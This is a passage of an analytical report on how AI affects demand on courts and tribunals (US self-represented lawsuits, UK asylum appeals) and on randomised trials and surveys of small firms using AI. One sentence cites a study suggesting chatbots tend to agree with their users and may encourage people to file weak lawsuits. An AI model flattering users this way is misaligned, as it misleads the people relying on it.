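They also looked for AI-generated text in the documents. They ran 200 random complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

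Shah and Levy don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase, but the combination is hard to explain without AI. The 18% is less informative than it looks, because the sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably has too few by people without a lawyer.

The new cases also generate more paperwork. Courts log every motion, reply and order as a docket entry. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from having more cases, since entries per case rose only 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3.

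Cases with lawyers also became busier, with 23% more entries each. Before AI, they outnumbered self-represented cases by about eight to one, so they probably added more entries in total. Lawyers may also be using AI to write more.

So far, the extra work hasn't visibly slowed the courts. Roughly the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as in 2015–2019, while the number that did so rose from about 2,000 a quarter to over 4,000. The courts did this even though only Congress can create more judgeships and, according to Shah and Levy, official guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI.

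The new cases may take little of a judge's time, or judges may be giving each one less attention, and docket entries can't show which. The federal courts are therefore good evidence that AI can bring in more work, but not yet that it makes people wait longer.

### Debt and politics as other explanations

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked economic hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. This should have increased the number of self-represented defendants, but that number fell. Hardship could still explain some of the rise if it led more people to sue a lender or fight a foreclosure without a lawyer.

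The political explanation is stronger. Federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of the public pulled back in 2025. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions. People may have gone to court themselves because nobody else would sue for them. This fits the kinds of case that increased and the timing of the largest jump, about 10,000 cases between fiscal 2024 and 2025. But it can't explain why the share had already reached 14.5% the year before.

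Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can wrongly flag people writing in a second language and have mostly been tested on text other than legal documents. This concern is largely resolved because Pangram flagged only one of the real legal complaints from 2019 to 2022. If Pangram misses AI text that people have reworded, the true share is higher than 18%.

Some of the flagged complaints were probably written by lawyers, so the sample can't show how many people without a lawyer use AI. The response obscures this better objection by wrongly describing all 1,600 sampled complaints as filed by people without a lawyer.

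### Unmet need or weaker claims

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* comes closer to answering that question by examining 12,842 complaints from people without a lawyer (*pro se* means representing oneself). The study scored each complaint on how even its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was and how many words typical of AI it contained. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, the share with high scores was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's launch than before. This method would miss people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

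The flagged complaints looked more professional, typically citing 6.0 legal sources per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. But courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add citations without strengthening the underlying claim, or may encourage people to file weak claims, partly because chatbots tend to agree with their users. The comparison covers only finished cases, 406 of them flagged, so the gap could change as slower cases end.

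The extra cases seem only slightly weaker than the old ones, despite the higher dismissal rate. Shah and Levy's counts suggest, as a rough estimate, that before AI about 2,000 self-represented cases ended within 180 days each quarter, and about 1,200 of them (60%) were dismissed. By spring 2025, there were about 2,000 more such cases a quarter, including about 1,300 more dismissals (65% of the increase).

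Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, so perhaps a quarter of the additional cases settled. Some of these plaintiffs probably had a good claim that they couldn't have brought without AI, while others may have accepted a small payment to drop the case. Dismissals are just as hard to interpret, since a person with a real grievance can sue in the wrong court or miss a deadline.

Two other findings bear on unmet need. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of flagged complaints came from people with no earlier case there, compared with 70% of unflagged ones, so most flagged complaints didn't come from serial litigants. But the new filers weren't especially poor, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a court fee waiver fell from 42% to 36%. The number with a waiver would still have risen by roughly 30%, because the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew.

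Experienced lawyers could measure unmet need properly by reading a random sample of complaints from before and after 2022, without knowing the dates, and judging how many contained a valid claim. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to think that a substantial minority of the extra cases meet a real need and that most of them end with the plaintiff getting nothing from the court.

### From the Home Office to the appeals tribunal

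British asylum claims are a clear example of a queue that moved. The Home Office makes the first decision, and most people it refuses can appeal to a tribunal, which the Ministry of Justice runs with its own judges and budget. The National Audit Office's *Data visualisation* of December 2025 follows cases through both stages.

| Year to March | Cases awaiting a first decision at year-end | Asylum appeals lodged | Asylum appeals completed |
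|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 138,059 | 8,019 | 7,752 |
| **2024** | 88,445 | 29,290 | 9,941 |
| **2025** | 78,373 | 40,667 | 18,490 |

Between March 2023 and March 2025, the first queue shrank by about 60,000 cases. In those two years, the tribunal received about 41,500 more asylum appeals than it completed, so the second queue grew by about 70% as much as the first shrank.

The faster decisions still helped many people. The Home Office granted protection or other leave to about 69,000 applicants in the year to March 2024, and they could get on with their lives. But about 68% of people refused in 2024–25 appealed, so they had to wait again.

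The queue for first decisions has since shrunk, while the queue for appeals has grown. The number of people waiting for a first decision fell from nearly 119,000 in July 2024 to 41,000, according to the Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026). *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026) reports that 90,341 asylum appeals were waiting at the end of June 2026, more than 17 times as many as at the start of the decade. Asylum appeals completed in early 2026 took 67 weeks on average, according to the June edition of the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

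The pressure on the tribunal may now be easing. In its September edition, the Ministry of Justice reports that the tribunal received 21% fewer immigration and asylum appeals in April to June than a year earlier, and completed 30% more. It still had 48% more open cases than a year before.

From January to March, the tribunal completed 34% more cases than a year earlier, but the number that judges decided rose by less than 5%. The rest of the increase came mainly from appeals that were withdrawn or that the tribunal struck out because nobody had paid the fee.

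### How much of the shift AI could explain

AI can't have started this shift. The Home Office made 112,635 first decisions in the year to March 2024, before it began piloting its AI tools that May. It made 94,135 the next year, when the pilots took place.

Policy and the number of claims mattered far more:

- **Refusals.** The Home Office granted 76% of claims it decided in 2022 and 48% in the year to March 2025. At the 2022 rate, it would have refused about 22,600 people that year instead of 49,051, and far fewer would have appealed.
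- **New claims.** The Institute for Fiscal Studies attributes more than half of the growth in asylum appeals since 2021 to a rise in the number of people claiming asylum. More recently, claims have fallen, by 21% in the year to June 2026 according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026*. This would have shortened the first queue even if caseworkers had worked no faster.
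- **Changes in the law.** From July 2023, the government stopped deciding claims from people who had arrived illegally since that March. It resumed a year later, with a new backlog to clear.

The tools may have had a small effect since then. If saving an hour on a 15-hour case raised output by the full 7%, AI would account for about 6,300 of the 96,000 claims the Home Office decided in the latest year. With 62% of claims refused and 68% of refusals appealed, that would add roughly 2,600 appeals, or 4% of the roughly 64,000 asylum appeals lodged in 2025–26. The true number is probably lower, because the pilots showed time savings but no rise in decisions.

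As with the American veterans' claims, separating the effect of AI from that of staffing would require figures for output per worker. In 2024–25 the Home Office had just over 2,200 asylum caseworking staff, who made about 43 first decisions each, which provides a baseline for later years.

For a government choosing where to spend money on AI, the tribunal now looks like the bottleneck. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the tribunal would have needed 35% more capacity to stop its backlog growing since 2021–22. An assistant that helped judges write faster might not add that much capacity. Better scheduling might achieve more, because the tribunal adjourned or postponed about 24% of its hearings in 2024–25, and the Home Office sometimes withdrew from a case too late for another to take its place.

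More accurate first decisions would also help. Judges allowed 45% of the asylum appeals they decided in 2024–25. An AI tool that prevented some of the wrong refusals could shorten the whole process by more than a year for the people concerned, even if it saved caseworkers no time. If it saved time but introduced mistakes, it could lengthen the process, and the delay wouldn't be visible in the Home Office's figures for decisions per week.

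### Other British disputes are rising, but nobody has counted the AI

Official figures show that disputes have risen in several areas where a chatbot could help people write their claims or appeals. In 2025–26, appeals over special educational needs rose by 23% to 29,000, and employment claims brought by individuals rose by 39% to 50,000. Benefit appeals rose by only 10% that year, but in April to June 2026 they were 55% higher than a year earlier.

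The Ministry of Justice doesn't attribute any of these increases to AI, and there are other causes. Demand for special educational support has been rising for a decade. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculates that about 60% of the growth in these appeals since 2016–17 came from more requests for support, and 40% from an increase in appeals per request. AI could have contributed to both increases recently, but the trend began long before ChatGPT.

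Backlogs can also grow because a tribunal completes fewer cases. The benefits tribunal completed 14% fewer appeals in 2025–26, so its queue would have grown even if no extra appeals had arrived.

PA Consulting's *How can government prepare for agentic flooding?* claims that AI is already causing surges in the number, length and complexity of submissions to public services. The reasoning is plausible. Filling in forms and writing letters used to take enough effort to put many people off, and AI agents could soon do both for them. But the firm advises governments on this problem, so its account is weaker evidence than an official count would be.

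No official series seems to record how many complaints, information requests, benefit claims or planning objections people write with AI. A tribunal or council could find out cheaply by repeating Shah and Levy's test on a few hundred of its own documents from each year since 2019. It should also record how long staff spend on each document, because a longer letter isn't necessarily harder to answer, and a clear appeal written with AI may take less time than a confused one written without it.

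### Charging for demand or turning it away

Private firms face some of the same pressure, but they have more ways to respond. Shah and Levy describe how *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, received about five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023, many of them written with AI. The magazine temporarily closed to new stories, whereas a court has to keep accepting lawsuits while it catches up.

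A firm benefits from extra demand if the customers pay. A consultancy with more work than it can handle can raise its prices or use the revenue to hire staff. Complaints, refund requests and job applications bring in no money, so they may overwhelm a firm as much as a council. The firm can still close a job advert early or make its complaints line harder to find, but it risks losing good applicants and customers.

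However, no firm can refuse to be sued, and some firms add to the public queue themselves. Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies use AI to file debt collection cases in state courts, and that they win many of these cases because the debtor never responds. The company benefits from faster drafting, while the court and the debtor bear much of the burden.

Public bodies can limit demand too, usually by changing the rules. Suing in an American federal court costs $405 unless the court waives the fee. Since 2013, most people in Britain who disagree with a benefit decision have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider it before they can appeal. Together with other reforms, this requirement helped cut the tribunals' backlog of appeals against public bodies from 313,000 cases in 2013 to 140,000 a year later.

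Rules that add a fee or an extra step can shorten a queue much faster than AI has anywhere so far, but the shorter queue may hide unmet need. Of the benefit appeals that reached a hearing in 2025–26, 59% succeeded, so unless such a rule mainly deters people with weak cases, it will also keep out many who would have won. When a claimant with a good case is put off, they go without the benefit and the benefits office saves money, unlike a company, which loses revenue when it turns customers away.

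## Whether small organisations gain when they do use AI

Small firms use AI less than large ones, but we can't infer from this how much they gain when they do use it. A bakery may not use AI because it's little help with baking, or because the owner has never had time to try it. Persuading more bakeries to use it would be worthwhile only in the second case. We can't measure the gain by comparing small firms that use AI with those that don't, because the owners with the most to gain probably started first. Two randomised trials avoid this problem, and they had very different results.

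### An AI adviser for 640 Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser they could message on WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to answer each question with three to five cheap, practical suggestions.

The researchers found 640 owners through Facebook adverts that didn't mention AI. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The owners ran fast-food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and cybercafés, and made an average profit of about 19,550 shillings a month, or roughly $120.

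The researchers chose 322 owners at random to receive the adviser and sent the other 318 links to business training guides. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guides, but sending them meant both groups received an offer of help and regular reminders. The researchers asked about profits and revenue in four surveys over the next two months, and 97% of the owners completed all four. Otis and colleagues give the averages in their published appendix.

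| Kenyan shillings, after the trial began | With the AI adviser | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monthly profit** | 25,987 | 25,699 |
| **Monthly revenue** | 54,832 | 51,392 |
| **Weekly profit** | 6,953 | 6,976 |
| **Weekly revenue** | 15,702 | 15,965 |

The largest gap, 7% in monthly revenue, could easily be due to chance because small firms' revenue varies so much. When Otis and colleagues combined the four measures, they found an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The trial didn't detect a worthwhile average gain, but the interval doesn't rule one out.

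The average combines gains for stronger businesses with losses for weaker ones. The adviser raised profits and revenue by about 15% for owners whose businesses had performed above the median before the trial, and lowered them by about 8% for the rest. The later published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10%.

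The loss is better established than the gain, which just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers planned in advance to compare stronger and weaker businesses. They also planned comparisons by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, which showed no clear difference. The gap between stronger and weaker businesses remains significant after a correction for testing all three. It is weaker on a scale similar to a logarithm, but Otis and colleagues argue that this scale gives too much weight to businesses with almost no revenue.

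### The same advice, different choices

It's surprising that weaker owners lost out here, because the least skilled agents gained most in the customer support study. Otis and colleagues looked for an explanation in the messages. Stronger and weaker owners asked about similar problems and got similar answers, with an average of about 24 suggestions each. The researchers also trained a program to tell from an owner's questions whether the owner was in the stronger or weaker half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

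Weaker and stronger owners followed different advice. With the adviser, weaker owners were 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their trade. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of a cybercafé owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

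A discount could do harm. If a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, cutting the price to 90 halves her profit on each sale, so she has to sell twice as many to make the same profit.

The two studies may disagree because good judgement matters more for a shopkeeper using AI than for a support agent. The agent gets a suggestion for one customer's problem and soon finds out whether it works, while the shopkeeper has to pick from two dozen ideas about the whole business and may wait weeks for the result.

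But the explanation is less certain than the result. Without the adviser, 55% of stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of weaker ones. With it, about 53% of weaker owners did, close to the rate for stronger owners without it. Discounts and adverts can't be bad for every business. Perhaps they didn't suit the weaker businesses, or the owners carried them out badly. An advert also costs money immediately and may bring in customers only after the two months the surveys covered.

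The trial also didn't compare AI with no AI. According to the appendix, 36% of owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and those without the adviser could keep using it. The magazine article says that 80% had never used a generative AI tool, which contradicts the appendix. A current model would probably give better advice than GPT-4, especially if it had access to the owner's accounts and could warn her that a discount would wipe out her profit.

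### Start-ups that learned how others used AI

In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (who also worked on the Kenyan trial) ran a trial with 515 high-growth start-ups and showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. They thought many firms fail to benefit from AI because they don't know where in their work it would be useful.

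The firms that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They didn't want more workers, and they sought 39.5% less outside investment.

Kim and colleagues found the largest gains among the top 10% of firms, so the 1.9-fold rise in average revenue is a poor guide to what one start-up should expect. Suppose that 90 out of 100 start-ups earn $1,000 a month and the other ten earn $50,000. If those ten reach $103,000 and the rest don't grow at all, average revenue is 1.9 times as high. The number of firms with paying customers also rose, which suggests that the real benefits were more widespread than in this example.

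It's an even poorer guide for a hairdresser. High-growth start-ups look for large new markets, and a successful one can sell the same software to thousands of customers. A hairdresser would need more chairs, more staff and many more customers to double her revenue.

The trial tested the effect of information rather than access, so it can't show which matters more. It does show that a firm with access to AI can still miss much of its value. The Pakistani court trial is consistent with this, since judges who got JudgeGPT with targeted training used it far more than those who got it with a general course.

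The start-ups may have done better than the Kenyan businesses partly because they saw what other firms had already done, while the Kenyan owners got a list of suggestions that nobody had tried in their business. But the start-ups' founders may also have been better at choosing ideas, and in both trials the gains were largest among the strongest firms.

Both trials are unusual because they measured revenue. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes the research on entrepreneurs as fragmented, with studies of single outcomes such as overconfidence or the quality of ideas.

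AI may also help people start businesses that wouldn't otherwise exist. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's launch, areas it classed as high in AI each gained about eight extra small firms per quarter, while fewer large firms started there. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) also found more people founding businesses alone, but no matching rise in high-quality ventures. New firms benefit their founders and customers, but they make business harder for the existing small firms they compete with.

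### Thirty dollars a month

Owners who keep paying for AI presumably think it's worth the money. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments by 4.6 million American firms with Chase bank accounts. By the end of 2025, 17.7% had paid for an AI service at least once.

The median paying firm spent about $80 a month in 2022 but only about $30 in 2025. The median fell because many new customers joined and mostly bought cheap subscriptions, not because existing customers cut back. Firms that first paid in 2019 increased their spending from about $50 a month to $90.

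About 30% of the firms that paid for generative AI in 2025 made at least 12 payments that year, up from 4% in earlier years. The 30% probably understates how many became regular users, because most firms that subscribed partway through the year would have made fewer than 12 payments. These payments suggest that many owners gain at least a little, though some may have forgotten to cancel. We can't tell from the payments whether anyone gains a lot, because an owner who values her time at $30 an hour needs to save only one hour a month to cover the price of a $30 monthly subscription.

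Whether a small firm pays for AI seems to depend more on having staff than on revenue. Among firms with annual revenue of $250,000 or less, 27.6% of those with employees had paid for AI, compared with 14.3% of those without. Among firms with higher revenue but no employees, the share was still only 19%. JPMorganChase suggests that people who run a business alone lack the time or skills to learn a new tool. Another possible reason is that firms with staff have more paperwork that AI can help with, such as rotas and job adverts.

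Payment data also miss most of the AI that small firms use. In July 2026, 83% of about 700 American owners reported using AI in their business, and 44% used it daily, according to Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026). That month, only about 16% of firms paid for an AI tool with a Chase business credit card, and most of those spent $50 or less. The others may have used free chatbots, AI features in software they already had, or a personal card. A firm that spends nothing on AI could therefore still gain from it.

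### What small firms report

For its report *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked small and medium-sized firms about the benefits of generative AI. It surveyed a representative sample of more than 5,000 firms in seven countries in late 2024, and 31% of them used generative AI.

| Effect of generative AI | Share of firms using it |
|---|---|
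| **Better performance by employees** | 65% |
| **Helped the firm scale up** | 35% |
| **Less work for staff, or for an owner working alone** | About a third |
| **Helped the firm compete with larger ones** | 29% |
| **Higher revenue** | 26% |
| **Less reliance on outside contractors** | 14% |
| **Need fewer staff** | 9% |
| **Need more staff** | 6% |

At least 39% of these firms thought their employees were performing better but didn't report higher revenue (65 minus 26). There is a similar gap in offices between minutes saved and extra output. Some firms may have had too few customers to turn better performance into revenue, and others may have seen revenue rise later.

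The share that reported less work, one third, is the closest these results come to measuring time saved. Someone who does the accounts on Sunday evenings benefits from having less work even if the business earns no more.

AI seems to help more with missing skills than with missing workers. Among firms that used it and had experienced a skill gap, 39% thought it had helped fill the gap. Among firms that didn't use it, 42% expected it could help with skill gaps, but only 24% with a shortage of workers. This is plausible, since a restaurant can use a chatbot to translate a contract but not to serve food. Firms that use AI still need skilled staff. In the same survey, 20% of users thought it had increased their need for highly skilled workers relative to others, and 9% thought it had reduced it.

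A more recent OECD survey seems to support the claim that the smallest firms gain most. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) covers 2,018 firms in 12 countries, but it breaks down the benefits by firm size only for Japan, where most of the answers came from.

| Japanese firms using AI | Significant or transformational benefits | At least moderate benefits |
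|---|---|---|
| **Self-employed** | 33% | 66% |
| **1–9 employees** | 31% | 72% |
| **10–49 employees** | 27% | 71% |
| **50–249 employees** | 22% | 71% |

Bianchini and colleagues emphasise the first column, where smaller firms do better, but this advantage disappears in the second column, where the self-employed come last. A person working alone can also change the whole business by changing her own habits, whereas a manager in a firm of 200 may see only part of what AI has changed. The firms were customers of online platforms such as Rakuten, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most.

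Other evidence doesn't favour small firms either. In the European study of company accounts, medium and large firms gained most, though much of the AI it covered was older. American finance executives at small and large firms expected almost the same gain in output per worker. It is therefore unproven that small organisations gain most from using AI. The Kenyan trial suggests that differences among small firms may matter at least as much as the difference between small and large ones.

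### Short of customers or short of time

Much of that variation probably depends on what limits a business. Suppose two electricians each pay £300 a year for an AI assistant that saves each of them two hours a week on quotes and invoices, or 92 hours over 46 working weeks.

The first electrician turns customers away because she has no time. If she spends the saved hours on jobs at £45 an hour, she earns an extra £4,140 a year. The second already has free afternoons, so he gets home earlier but earns nothing extra and is £300 worse off.

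The second electrician might do better by using AI to find customers. If replying to enquiries faster won him one extra £150 job a month, he would earn another £1,800 a year. Many small firms seem to be trying something like this. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 70% of the firms that used standard AI tools used them to create marketing content, although the sample included many retailers.

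But most of those extra jobs would probably come from other electricians in the same town. The town as a whole gains only if customers get better service or buy work they would otherwise have gone without. The Kenyan trial also suggests that more advertising doesn't always pay for itself.

A firm that can't hire is in much the same position as the first electrician. If AI saves a restaurant manager an hour on bookings and supplier emails, she can spend it serving customers. That might let the restaurant keep a few more tables open, though it wouldn't replace a missing waiter.

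The owners who would gain most from saving time have the least time to learn how. In the OECD's 2026 survey, 38% of firms named lack of time for training as an obstacle to using digital tools, and 39% named maintenance costs.

None of these trials and surveys covered small councils or charities. A debt advice charity with a waiting list resembles the busy electrician, since its advisers could use any saved time to help more people. But helping them brings in no revenue, so the charity would have to pay for an AI assistant out of grants or donations. A clerk who works ten hours a week for a village council can save only a fraction of those hours, although help with an unfamiliar planning rule might be worth more to the council than the time saved. Citizens Advice Scotland reported encouraging savings, but the government chose that case as a success story. A charity with many branches could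 find out more by giving an AI assistant to half of them at random, then counting the people each branch helped and checking the quality of the advice.

### Paying for subscriptions or helping owners use them

In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 64% of small firms wanted direct financial support for digital technology, while 24% wanted cheaper and more flexible training. But at $30 a month, cost usually isn't their main problem, and firms would probably ask for money whether or not it was.

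A subsidy would also go largely to firms that already pay. Suppose 180,000 of a country's million small firms have a subscription costing $360 a year. If the government offers to pay half and the number of subscribers rises to 250,000, it spends $45 million a year (250,000 × $180) to gain 70,000 subscribers, or about $640 for each. Giving those 70,000 firms free subscriptions would cost only $360 each, but the government can't identify them.

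Some firms also have good reasons not to use AI. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 57% of the firms without generative AI thought it didn't suit their work. Some of them may be wrong, but a subsidy wouldn't help them see where AI could be useful.

The case for training and advice is stronger. A small firm that finds a good use for AI has little reason to tell its competitors, so they have to discover it themselves. A government or trade association can collect such examples once and share them with thousands of firms, as the researchers did in the start-up trial. The OECD discussion paper *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* also argues that wider adoption isn't enough without investment in workers' skills and other assets.

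Existing programmes reach few firms. Only 16.5% of firms in the 2026 survey had received public support for digital technology, and 65% of the rest didn't know such support existed. In Greece, Japan and Korea, the countries with enough answers to compare, no more than 4% of firms had received government-supported training.

Training takes the learner's time as well as money for a teacher, though. A two-day course of about 16 hours would use up all the time the busy electrician saved in her first eight weeks, so a short session built around her own quotes and invoices would suit her better. Training might be wasted on the electrician with free afternoons unless it helped him find work.

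The Kenyan results are a reason to be careful about giving general business advice by chatbot, particularly to struggling firms. A programme could ask owners for their costs before suggesting a discount, and offer them a talk with a human adviser before they spend much on advertising. It should also track the profits of stronger and weaker firms separately for at least a year.

Governments could learn whether such a programme works by choosing at random which towns get it first. Comparing whole towns would show whether a town's small businesses earned more in total, or whether the trained ones had only taken customers from other local businesses.
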